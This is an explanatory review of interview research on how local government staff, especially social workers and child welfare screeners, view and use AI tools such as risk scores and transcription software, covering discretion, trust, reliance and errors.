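# What Local Government Staff Say About AI Tools: Findings from Interview Studies on Adoption, Trust and Risk

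## Frontline officials, their discretion and the AI tools they meet

Local governments decide who gets a flat in public housing, which families a child-protection worker visits and how much help an elderly resident receives at home. Since the 2010s, some have used statistical models to sort such cases. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also bought or tested software that drafts letters, summarises meetings and answers residents' questions. Researchers in several countries have interviewed social workers, caseworkers, city managers and procurement officers who use these tools, oversee them or have been offered them. Four views recur, and one person can hold several of them. Some officials expect AI to free them from paperwork, and some hold that no tool can judge a case. Others fear that staff will take the blame for a tool's errors, or think that local government lacks the expertise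 and leverage to use AI well.

Much of the disagreement is about discretion, an official's freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case. Most researchers in this field still start from a theory that is more than forty years old and barely covers computers.

### Lipsky's account of frontline work

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with residents and have substantial discretion in their work. Examples include teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and housing staff. He argues that these employees make policy as well as carry it out, in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". A legislature writes the rules, but residents experience them only as officials apply them, and thousands of these officials' decisions add up to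 what the agency actually does.

The offices are crowded because there is always more work than they have the resources to do. Lipsky describes how a legal-aid lawyer might represent 80 to 100 clients but work actively on only a dozen of their cases. An observer of one American court found that it handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky argues that adding staff or hours does not solve this, because demand for a public service tends to rise until it uses up the supply. This is relevant to any tool that promises to save time. To cope with the workload, officials invent shortcuts. They sort people into types, ration their attention and settle for routines that get them through the day.

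Dissatisfied clients can do little, because someone who needs welfare, public housing or a free lawyer usually has nowhere else to go. Poorer people depend on more of these agencies, and if one client gives up, another takes their place. Agencies also find it hard to measure the quality of their work, so they track what they can count. Lipsky cites an employment office that began to judge its counsellors by the number of people they placed in jobs, after which the counsellors turned to the clients who were easiest to place.

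Suppose a city's rules send any applicant who refuses a flat to the bottom of the waiting list, and an applicant misses a viewing. The rules do not cover missed appointments, so the housing officer has discretion. She can record a refusal, which takes a minute and releases the flat to the next household. Or she can telephone, learn that the applicant was in hospital and book a second viewing, which keeps the flat empty for longer and delays her other cases. Both options are within the rules. But if most officers in a busy office take the quicker one, treating a missed viewing as a refusal becomes the city's policy in practice, even though no council voted for it.

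Lipsky describes a real case similar to this invented example. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule, particularly on behalf of the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, interpreted the exceptions generously and located some missing files but not others. The integration plan failed because the discretion that let staff respond to individual people also let them get around the rule.

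Scarcity shapes such choices in ways officials may not notice. Pokharel (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treats discretion as overriding an official priority order and examines the records of a homelessness service. Caseworkers overrode the recommended priority more often when recent departures had freed scarce housing places, and less often when the programmes were full. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns are descriptive and do not show whether the overrides helped the people concerned.

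Lipsky argues that better rules cannot simply replace discretion, because situations are often too complicated for a fixed format and the public wants officials to notice special circumstances as well as to be impartial. More rules can even increase discretion, since staff who have too many to apply must choose which to enforce. He thought society was unwilling to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". He acknowledges that his theory assumes heavy caseloads, vague goals and clients without alternatives, and he expected social workers in a small town with a stable population to behave quite differently from those in a large city.

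### Managers and specialists

In Lipsky's description, managers care about results, costs and whatever might expose the agency to criticism, so they try to narrow the discretion that frontline staff try to keep. Neither side can simply impose its will, because managers can withhold a promotion or a convenient shift, and workers can do the minimum or follow every rule so rigidly that the service stops working.

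His book hardly mentions the procurement officers who buy software, the IT staff who configure it or the analysts who build models from the agency's data. Yet these specialists now make some of the decisions the housing officer used to make. Someone has to decide whether her screen offers a box for "missed, reason unknown" or only "accepted" and "refused", and that decision may affect more applicants than any single officer will meet in a career.

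The difference affects what interviewees can report firsthand. A caseworker can describe what happens when a tool's summary of a home visit is wrong. A city manager who has never used the tool can explain why the city bought it, but can give only a secondhand account of the home visit.

### Do computers curtail discretion, enable it or move it?

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) makes the best-known argument that computers take away officials' discretion, using the history of the Dutch national student grants agency. Its officials once knew many applicants personally and decided almost freely. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a student he had seen arrive by car. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each automated step required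 staff to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, employees typed in forms and the computer decided. From the mid-1990s applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last a system-level bureaucracy. They do not regret the loss of every old practice, such as officials looking out of the window to see who had a car. But they argue that discretion passed to the designers, who must decide what a vague legal term means before they can write it into software. The designers of the student-grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses in this way, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

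Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Rules of the form "if this, then that" are easier to turn into code than a law that tells an official to weigh several interests. In a later chapter, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that a computer made 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decides some 90 percent of income tax returns. They make no claims about social work, the police, schools or courts, though they see some of the same trends there. Both of their examples are national agencies. The nearest municipal equivalents are parking fines and simple benefit claims, while a child-protection visit is well outside the core of the theory.

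Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, called this position the curtailment thesis and contrasted it with an enablement thesis, which holds that technology gives frontline workers new resources for action. On this view, a caseworker with a full history on the screen can judge better than one with half a paper file. Zouridis and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in automated Dutch agencies still interpreted and made choices, but that the system no longer showed this discretion. The housing officer with only two boxes, for example, may enter "accepted", telephone the applicant and correct the record the next week, while the data look standard to her manager.

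Reviews of this literature have not settled the debate. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles published up to January 2017 and suggested that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones. Northcott (2025), in *Automating street‐level discretion*, still describes the extent of their influence on discretion as unclear.

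More recent writing on AI examines where discretion ends up in the organisation. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of a city government. They start from the familiar trade-off between discretion and accountability, which is an official's duty to explain and justify decisions to someone with the power to question them. The more officials fit decisions to individual cases, the harder it becomes to audit those decisions against a common standard. Goldsmith and Yang think AI can ease this trade-off because software takes over routine work and leaves the hard cases to staff, while the data it uses also let supervisors see what staff have done. In the Swedish municipalities of Mölndal and Malmö, software prepares decisions on social assistance by carrying out fixed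 clerical steps, and caseworkers make the final decision.

This is an optimistic reading. The paper is mainly conceptual, and its claim that discretion and accountability can grow together rests on a diagram and selected cases, with no measurements of either. Some of its own cases count against this claim. In Swiss employment services, scores for jobseekers' employability nudged caseworkers towards the "easier" clients, much as placement targets had done in Lipsky's employment office. Goldsmith and Yang also warn that a city which treats AI as an ordinary technical purchase may leave value-laden choices to a supplier's designers. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), discretion now tends to move from many street-level officials to a few system designers and data analysts.

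It seems safest to assess separately for each tool whether it redistributes discretion. An officer's formal authority over the final decision is little evidence that she has discretion in practice if she has two minutes per file and must write a justification every time she disagrees with the tool.

### Three kinds of tool

The answer also depends on the technology, which research has often described vaguely. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, examined 91 much-cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 41 percent drew broader conclusions than the system they had studied could support. The Dutch grant computers followed rules written by people, but the tools officials discuss in interviews about AI mostly work differently.

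**Risk scores.** A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from past records to estimate how likely an outcome is in a case. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses one that rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The underlying method, as Rystrøm and colleagues describe it, is logistic regression. The model multiplies each item in a family's record (x) by a weight (b) estimated from earlier cases, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

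p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

An expert can inspect the weights, which makes this one of the more transparent kinds of AI. But the weights are based on past records, so if an agency investigated some neighbourhoods more than others, the weights will reflect that imbalance.

**Generative AI for drafting and transcription.** Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, produce text or other content on request. They are built on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by adding one likely fragment after another. An AI transcription tool converts a recorded conversation into text, and a language model then usually drafts a summary or case note from it. The draft can read well and still contain something nobody said, so employers usually ask for a human in the loop, a person who reviews the output before it takes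 effect. An outside company has normally trained the model, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an agency may then rely on the supplier's general test results instead of testing the tool on its own work. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check either, because the explanation may not reflect how it produced the text.

**Chatbots for residents.** Older chatbots match a question to a scripted answer. Newer ones pass the question to a language model, often with relevant pages from the city's website, and the model writes a reply. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to help business owners with local regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. No official checks a chatbot's reply before the resident sees it, so staff tend to learn of errors afterwards, from complaints or the logs. Goldsmith and Yang describe a more systematic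 use of these logs in Norway, where municipal staff read anonymised conversations with the chatbot Kommune-Kari to find out where residents get stuck.

After the missed viewing, a risk score might rank the applicant as likely to miss another appointment, a language model might draft the letter removing her from the top of the list, and a chatbot might tell her, rightly or wrongly, that she can still rebook. Only the score gives the officer a prediction about her, but the wording of the letter and the chatbot's answer can determine whether she contests the refusal.

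### How an interview study works

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher follows a list of topics but lets the respondent raise others. Researchers typically find respondents through an agency that agrees to take part, through professional networks, or by asking each person to suggest colleagues. They choose people by post to cover a range of roles, and often stop after a dozen to a few dozen interviews, when new ones add little. They record and transcribe the conversations, then code them by attaching short labels to passages, such as "checks draft against own notes" or "worried about audit". They group related labels into themes, such as responsibility for errors. The published findings are usually these themes, illustrated with quotations.

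Interviews are good at revealing reasons, experiences and unofficial practices. A database may show that an officer changed "refused" to "rescheduled", but only the officer can explain that the system would otherwise have closed the file. Similarly, Pokharel's records show when caseworkers overrode the priority order, but not why. Goldsmith and Yang, whose own paper contains no interviews, call for in-depth interviews and ethnographic case studies because administrative culture and local structure shape how staff use AI, and surveys capture these influences poorly.

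An interview study cannot establish how common a view is. If 14 of 20 caseworkers distrust a risk score, the share among all caseworkers could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about 85 percent, even if the 20 were chosen at random. The samples in these studies are not random. Enthusiasts volunteer, a manager may choose whom to put forward, and people who have left the job over a new system are hard to find. A theme that turns up in many separate studies deserves more confidence, though the same kinds of people may have volunteered each time.

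Interviews also cannot establish that people act as they say. An official who tells a researcher that she always checks the draft may believe it and still skip the check at the end of the day. Some conduct is also awkward to admit, and a Boston housing clerk would probably not tell an interviewer that he had deliberately misplaced certain files. Researchers need observation, case records or experiments to test such statements.

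### Adoption, trust, reliance and perceived risk

Interview reports often treat several distinct concepts as one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) found the same problem in 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust overlap in these studies, and researchers often use the terms interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it. The review concerns the general public, but the confusion matters at least as much in studies of officials, because their use of a tool affects other people.

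An organisation adopts a tool when it makes the tool part of its ordinary work. A contract for a tool that nobody uses is not adoption, and neither is a pilot, which is a limited trial before a decision on wider use. Staff may also use tools their employer has not approved, which researchers call informal use or shadow AI.

Trust is what an official believes about a tool, and reliance is whether the official acts on its output. A caseworker may doubt a risk score but follow it because departing from it means extra paperwork. Another may think well of the score but ignore it because she already knows the family. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study in which Pennsylvania courts had adopted a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, but judges often disregarded the scores because they did not know how the tool worked. Reliance can go wrong in opposite ways, through automation bias (following the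 machine against other evidence) or selective adherence (following it mainly when it agrees with what one already believes).

Perceived risk is what an official thinks could go wrong, how likely it is and who would bear the consequences. It varies with the official's job. A social worker may worry that the tool will invent a sentence in a case note, while the head of IT may worry about where the recording is stored. Officials can also see risk in a tool they think works well. A social worker can consider a transcription tool accurate and still leave it off during a home visit because she thinks the client will say less if recorded.

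## The view that AI frees staff from paperwork

Officials who welcome AI tend to point to the time they spend on paperwork. A social worker who leaves a transcription tool off during a home visit, for example, still has to write up the visit, often in the evening. These officials want software to do the recording and drafting so they can spend more time with residents, but they want to keep making the decisions themselves.

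In semi-structured interviews published in 2024, UK social work professionals all described overwhelmingly negative experiences of technology in social care, and all disliked algorithmic systems that make or steer decisions. But they were strongly interested in AI that would cut the time they spent on administrative tasks. The researchers recommended that developers design tools with practitioners, whose trust they would first have to regain. The later enthusiasm for transcription tools is consistent with these answers and does not mean that social workers now accept risk scores.

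### Why the paperwork matters so much

Social workers spend only about 20 percent of their working week in direct contact with the people they support, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker is an associate director. They spend much of the rest on documentation. At least one council looked into hiring clerks to do some of this work before it looked into AI.

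That council was Dumfries and Galloway, which covers a large rural area of south-west Scotland. Stephen Morgan, its service director for social work, described its experience in February 2026 at *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. The council had trouble recruiting and keeping social workers, and two national reports had named bureaucracy as a main reason why people left the profession or never entered it. So it examined how its children and families staff spent their time. They worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week. They spent more than a day a week travelling and about a third of their time on administration. Some of that administration was essential, but other people could have done part of it. The council had no budget for extra clerks, and Morgan would have had to cut frontline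 posts to pay for them.

He then saw a demonstration of Magic Notes, a transcription tool made by Beam. The council first tried it in its adult support and protection team, which had many vacancies and handles complex, legally required work. Staff felt they were getting on top of their case notes for the first time in a long while. Morgan put the time saved at "up to nine hours a week on average", which leaves the typical saving unclear. He said from the start that the purpose was not to cut costs or give people more cases.

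He made two further arguments that are, if anything, stronger than the one about hours, and the first concerns attention. In a supervision session, a social worker and her senior used to stop whenever they agreed an action so that one of them could write it down. With the tool running, they can keep talking. Some staff thought that stopping to take notes had used 30 to 40 percent of the time in complex meetings.

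The second point is about the record itself. Adults who were in care as children sometimes ask to see their files, which may be the only account they have of those years. Morgan recalled that his notes were very detailed when he was newly qualified and grew shorter as he gained experience and had less time. Abbreviated notes are a good example of the coping routines Lipsky described, and they leave the person in the file with a less complete record. A transcript lets the worker put a child's own words into the note, which hardly anyone can do from memory or in longhand.

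Morgan calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist in one. The comparison explains much of the tool's appeal, because a typist does not threaten anyone's discretion. But it is only partly accurate, because the tool, unlike a typist, selects what to leave out. Jed Meers, a legal scholar at the University of York who spoke at the same webinar, thought the comparison was good as long as staff used the tool only in that way.

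Morgan chose the tool and is responsible for it, so he speaks as an advocate. The council planned to repeat its study of staff time after a full year of use, and until then Morgan was relying mainly on what staff had said in the pilot. He made training compulsory but did not require staff to use the tool. About 300 of the 1,100 staff the council trained were using it regularly after nine or ten months. Some of the others were sceptical or not yet confident with it.

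### From home visit to official record

Suppose a ten-year-old girl tells a visiting social worker that her parents' arguments keep her awake at night. The steps below mostly follow Morgan's description of practice in Dumfries and Galloway. Other councils and products differ in the details.

Some choices that shape the note come before the visit. The council gave Beam 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good case notes, which Beam used to build a template that tells the tool what to pick out of a conversation and how to phrase it. Morgan warned that a council that asks only for a general case note is more likely to get stigmatising, machine-sounding language.

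At the house, the social worker explains the tool, says she can switch it off at any point and puts her phone on the table. If the family declines, she uses pen and paper. If they agree, she saves her first few minutes because she does not have to write while the girl is talking. The first errors can also arise at this stage. Recordings are poor when several people talk at once or when they are made on a hospital ward. Speech recognition can also do worse with some accents, speech impediments and people whose first language is not English.

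The software then turns the recording into text. It may mishear a name, which a careful reader can catch, but silences can cause less obvious errors. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning from Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, that some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the sound is poor or a pause is long. This makes the transcript more likely to be readable, but also more likely to contain invented sentences. In the girl's case, a long pause before she answers a question about home may be the most important moment of the visit, and such a tool might fill it.

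Next, the social worker selects a template and the tool drafts the note. This step probably saves her the most time, since she would otherwise have typed the whole note. But what the draft includes depends on the template. Morgan admitted that he often defaults to the one for general meetings, which keeps in the weather and the football results, while the template for formal supervision removes them. With the wrong template, the note about the girl could say more about her dog than about her parents' arguments. A stricter template could leave out something important because it sounds like small talk.

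She then has to check the draft, and the time she saves depends on how long that takes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the note would have taken her 60 minutes to write. If she reads the draft through in 2 minutes, she saves 58. If she spends 50 minutes comparing it line by line with what she remembers and rewriting the clumsy passages, she saves 10. A large reported saving could therefore come from a good draft or from a hasty check, and the social worker may not be able to tell which. Morgan accepts that staff will sometimes spend as long on a note as they did before.

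Finally, she copies the note into Mosaic, the council's case management system, after which colleagues read it as her own account. Magic Notes cannot write to Mosaic directly, and Morgan said he would refuse to use it if it could, because copying by hand makes someone take responsibility for the text. Some other councils are considering automating the transfer. In Dumfries and Galloway, line managers are also meant to check that notes are personal to the family.

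Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete the recording after 90 days at most, and Lefley says that the tools delete audio after 30 days as standard. If the girl's mother disputes a sentence in court after that, nobody can play back the conversation. Lefley also warns that a parent could falsely claim an error, knowing that no recording exists to disprove it. She points out that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases. Handwritten notes had no recording behind them either, but the social worker had written the disputed sentence herself and could at least explain why.

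### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The fullest interview evidence on these tools comes from the study Parker describes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent UK research body, published it in February 2026 in a report also called *Scribe and prejudice?* The researchers conducted 39 interviews on adult and children's social care across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult social care law.

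Published accounts differ on who the 39 interviewees were. CASCAIDr says they were social workers and managers. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the British Association of Social Workers' magazine *Professional Social Work*, describes 39 social workers, including senior staff involved in procurement. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the project, gave CELCIS the most complete description. He said most were social workers who had used the tools, but the group also included senior managers who buy and evaluate them, and experts from industry and universities, so fewer than 39 were frontline users.

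The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* reports that almost all the social workers said the tools had helped them meaningfully, though not equally. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, which could save them several hours a week. Many most valued the difference the tools made to their lives outside work. People told the researchers that they had a nine-to-five job for the first time in years, and one no longer turned on her laptop at weekends or worked into the early hours. Bruff added that the tools particularly helped neurodivergent staff, who can struggle with the workload.

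Some of the saved time went to residents. One social worker used it to keep in touch with children between visits, including by WhatsApp, and to ask how their day at school had been. Previously, she had managed only the contact the law required. Others cleared backlogs or prepared court documents, and one said she could see four times as many people in a month. Like Morgan's staff, many felt more present when they were not taking notes. They also thought the tool kept information they would have forgotten.

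Residents may experience the meeting differently from social workers. Meers and his colleagues gave English carers one of three written scenarios of a social care needs assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary that the social worker checked. The third also had an AI summary but didn't mention anyone checking it. Carers rated the checked AI version above handwritten notes on transparency and on whether it gathered enough information for a fair decision. But they rated it lower on privacy and on whether it treated the person as a person and not just a case. Ratings for the unchecked version fell sharply on almost everything. Carers were reacting to a text, not a real visit, so the ratings are weak evidence about real assessments, but they are a reason not to rely on social workers' accounts of how the meeting felt to the other person.

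Some social workers saved only two or three minutes here and there, and those who checked every line sometimes saved nothing. Professional Social Work reports that some councils had made the process too complicated, and that some staff felt they had too little training to benefit. One social worker thought a transcript would be useless to her because her conversations are casual and jump between subjects.

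The employer's reason for buying the tool also made a difference. In one authority that wanted to reduce its backlog, social workers dealt with many more cases but worked the same long hours, and they were disappointed. In another that wanted to improve work-life balance, social workers were delighted to log off at five, but they did not describe the deeper improvements in their work that others had. One manager wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two. Most of the social workers said that, so far, they decided for themselves how to use the time they saved, although one team leader expected that targets might change this. In Lipsky's terms, demand would then be using up the new supply, and finding out whether this has happened requires measured data as well as interviews.

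Even the enthusiasts had seen the tools make things up. In the most serious example, a draft said that a client had expressed suicidal thoughts when the client had not mentioned suicide. The social worker noticed the error and removed it, but told the researchers that it could have had consequences later if it had gone into the case note. A recorded suicide risk can change what a service does next, and the line could reappear in every later summary of the file.

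Most of the other errors were less dramatic. Drafts contained "gibberish", misspelt names or the names of the wrong people, and some described the weather or a pet in detail. Several social workers found the style too formal and academic and not centred on the person. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. A slight but persistent gender bias in how a tool summarises people, which Parker mentions, would be much harder to spot because no single note would look wrong.

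Some errors reached official files. One social worker had seen a child's record that contained wrong names and a passage about someone's cat because a colleague had not proofread the draft. According to Bruff, nobody said this happened in their own notes, but people worried about their colleagues' notes, which suggests that some staff miss errors in their own. Councils' own evaluations could seldom show how often such errors get through, because most measured time saved rather than the quality of the records.

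All the local authorities relied on the social worker as the human in the loop, but they had little agreement on what that involved. Some social workers spent about two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before they pasted the text into the system. Others went through it line by line, and Parker reports that some spent hours. They all described this as checking the draft, so a manager who asks only whether staff check their notes will learn very little about how thoroughly they do it.

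The social workers took full responsibility for the text, and Bruff says they saw this as part of their professional ethics. The risk to clients they raised most often was data protection, but they assumed that the council or the supplier was dealing with it. A few pointed out that paper notes left in a drawer had not been very safe either. The researchers were less comfortable with this division of responsibility. They asked whether a social worker should answer for the behaviour of a model built by a company in Silicon Valley, and warned that she could face professional or legal consequences for its mistakes.

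The interviewees and their employers disagreed most about when to use the tool. Some local authorities had banned AI transcription from statutory work, meaning tasks the law requires, such as child-protection inquiries, but Dumfries and Galloway had chosen a statutory team for its pilot. Some police forces doubted the tools' accuracy, so they did not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children. Health services have separate rules for such tools in clinical settings. A social worker who deals with all three organisations in the same week has to remember which rules apply to each meeting.

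Individual social workers also set their own limits on using the tool. Some would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia because it might distress them. Some children associated a recording device with a police interview, and in a crisis there was no time for a meaningful conversation about consent. Other social workers used the tool only for internal meetings, or for transcripts but not summaries. Families seldom objected. Morgan found this too, but he noted that those who refused were parents or carers. Children may go along with an adult who has power over them. Some staff whose council had a general Microsoft Copilot licence also began transcribing with it outside any pilot.

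All this testimony comes from places that were already using the tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* explains that the project set out to work with local authorities that were piloting them. Parker herself calls the sample small, and most interviewees were users. Their praise for the tools is therefore less informative than their reports of serious errors, since people who depend on a tool have little reason to exaggerate its faults. It is also unclear how far any of this applies outside social care, because planning and finance officers draft letters and reports but don't have home visits to record.

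The researchers called for clearer guidance and a national centre to evaluate AI in public services. They also wanted central government to extend its trials of Minute, its own transcription tool. In November 2026 two ministries published some guidance for England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) covers children's and adults' services, but councils have no legal duty to follow it. The accompanying press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), presents the guidance much as the officials in this section would, as a way to cut paperwork and free time for care.

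### Writing as part of thinking

Many social workers have a more basic objection, which would hold even if the tools never made a mistake. To write a case note, a social worker has to decide what mattered in the visit, how one thing relates to another and what is still unclear, and she may never do that thinking if software writes the note. Slides from another CELCIS webinar list this among the risks of generative AI, and state that writing notes encourages deeper thinking and reflection and that staff could lose the skill of summarising.

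Some of the institute's interviewees at least partly agreed, worrying that the tools removed their professional judgement and their own voice from the record. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, research carried out in 2025 for the regulator Social Work England, found a related concern that the software might alter the voices of the people the records describe. It also found that ethical worries and the lack of a framework for using AI often deterred social workers and employers from adopting it.

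People who welcome the tools reply that much of the thinking happens during the conversation, and that a social worker who is listening properly thinks better than one who is trying to write at the same time. Many of the institute's interviewees said the tools added to their professional practice. Parker contrasts this with earlier data systems, which had conflicted with professional judgement.

A second answer comes from some social workers who do not record the visit but talk to the tool in the car afterwards. They still have to choose what to say and in what order, so the tool only saves them the typing. It may mishear the social worker, but not the family. This practice is the closest to Morgan's Dictaphone and seems to lose the least reflection. However, it loses the child's exact words, and capturing those was one of the best reasons for recording the visit.

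A third answer is that staff do their thinking when they check a note instead of when they write it. Morgan expects staff to edit every note, and at first perhaps to rewrite it completely until it sounds like them. That shift is plausible for someone who works through a draft with the visit fresh in her mind, but much less plausible for someone who spends two minutes on it, and the institute found staff who did each. Bruff described the general change as a move from writing records to judging records written by a machine, and said that nobody yet understands how this affects care work.

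The objection also tends to compare the tool with ideal note-taking. A tired social worker who types four lines at eleven at night is probably not reflecting deeply either, and Parker allows that a carefully used tool may produce records as good as, or better than, a stretched social worker's own notes. This seems to answer much of the objection for experienced staff with heavy caseloads, but it is less convincing for new staff. Morgan wrote long, detailed notes when he was newly qualified and shortened them later, once he presumably knew what he could leave out. A social worker who has edited drafts since her first week will not have had that practice, and interviews held in 2025, when the tools were still new, could not show whether she is worse off without it.

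## The view that a tool cannot judge a case

The social workers who welcomed transcription tools still wanted to decide each case themselves. Officials who work with risk scores often explain this view by saying that a decision about a person depends on things that are seldom recorded in a database, such as how a caller sounded, what happened at the weekend or whether a father ever sees his child.

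*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example from an outreach worker in an American county. The county ranks homeless people for housing with a model based partly on emergency-room visits. Someone might go to the emergency room every week for two years and then stop. The records would suggest that this person is doing better, but the outreach team may find that they have moved into a tent and are probably in worse health than before.

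Agencies create administrative records when people come into contact with them, so a person who avoids hospitals, has only just become homeless or uses a free clinic has few records. As the same outreach worker put it, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". Adding more data of the same kind would not help, because nobody recorded the missing information, though an official who has met the person may know it. On this view, officials should at least be free to set a score aside, and a few of them want no score at all.

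### How the Allegheny score reaches a hotline worker

The best-documented tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces Allegheny County's child welfare score of 1 to 20. Hotline staff have used it since 2016 on reports of possible maltreatment that state law lets the county either investigate or dismiss (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, not whether someone is hurting the child today. Much of the workers' criticism is based on that difference.

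*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how call screeners receive and use the score. Someone such as a teacher or relative phones the hotline. The call screener asks questions, looks up the family in public records and writes a report, which lists the people involved and puts the allegation into a category such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse". She then runs the tool, which pulls hundreds of items from administrative databases and shows her a score without giving reasons. She recommends that the county either investigate or dismiss the report. Her supervisor sees the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the decision.

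The county treats an investigation as mandatory when the score is 18 or above. A supervisor who disagrees must follow an override procedure and write out the reasons. Staff also described a rule that sends high-risk reports about children under three straight to investigation. The caseworker who then visits the family does not see the score.

Most of the inputs describe the family's past. Earlier reports and additional parents or alleged perpetrators raise the score, while additional children lower it. The model gives more weight to infants and toddlers than to teenagers. In 2018 the county removed public welfare records from the model and, at workers' request, added the category of the allegation. That category is one of the few ways that what the screener hears on the phone can affect the score.

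### What the hotline workers did with the score

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline twice within two weeks, about five years after the county introduced the tool. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. Both groups said they decided mainly on the details of the allegation. In one case, the score seemed to be high because the tool had counted the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no data on the visits, and staff sent the report for investigation.

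Repeated reports caused particular trouble because they raise the score, and parents in a custody fight sometimes report each other again and again. A screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognise this pattern. One screener said that such a family would eventually get a score that called for an investigation, whatever the latest report was about. A supervisor complained of high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school.

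Staff had to guess at how the tool reached these scores. The county published a good deal about the model but told its workers little, so that they would not manipulate what they entered. Workers made a game of predicting scores, and they ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often right. But one screener was sure that a niece, a good mother whose three children have three different fathers, would get a high score if anyone reported her. This was only partly consistent with the model, in which more parents raise the score and more children lower it. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Workers seem to have had good reasons to doubt the score in general, but weaker grounds for saying how wrong it was about a given family.

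Screeners also disagreed with the county about what the tool should predict. They look for immediate danger to a child, but the designers deliberately chose a two-year horizon so that staff would consider longer-term risk as well. Some staff were open to this but did not know how to combine the two kinds of risk, and others thought long-term risk was not theirs to judge. One screener pointed out that only their own agency can remove a child, so its involvement raises the chance of the outcome the model predicts. This is probably their most serious objection, because it would still apply even if the predictions were accurate.

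Staff's accounts of their own reliance on the score are less dependable. Some said it never changed their recommendations, but the researchers then watched one of them switch from dismissing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, even though it was below the mandatory level. An analytics team reviewed overrides at monthly meetings, and some workers admitted following scores against their own judgement, partly so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool.

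### Editing the score to fit the child

Hotline staff in Allegheny County can disagree with the score but can barely influence it. In Wisconsin, child welfare staff fill in the form used to calculate the score themselves, and many have learned to fill it in to get the result they want.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on a two-year study of a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services under contract to the state. The agency is not a local government, but it has to use the tools the state prescribes. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff. Eight were child welfare supervisors and six worked to find children permanent homes. The others were two case managers, two data specialists, a programme director and a clinical therapist. The researchers wanted experienced people, and most case managers leave within two years,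 so the frontline view in this study comes largely from people who supervise or advise frontline staff.

The tool they disliked was CANS, short for Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths. A caseworker scores 104 items about a foster child based on what the foster parents say, first within 30 days of the child's arrival and then every six months. Its designers meant it as a shared way of describing what a child needs. Policymakers later added calculations that now use the scores to determine which mental health services the child should have, which of five levels of foster home is suitable and how much the state pays the foster parents. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said this had harmed social work practice.

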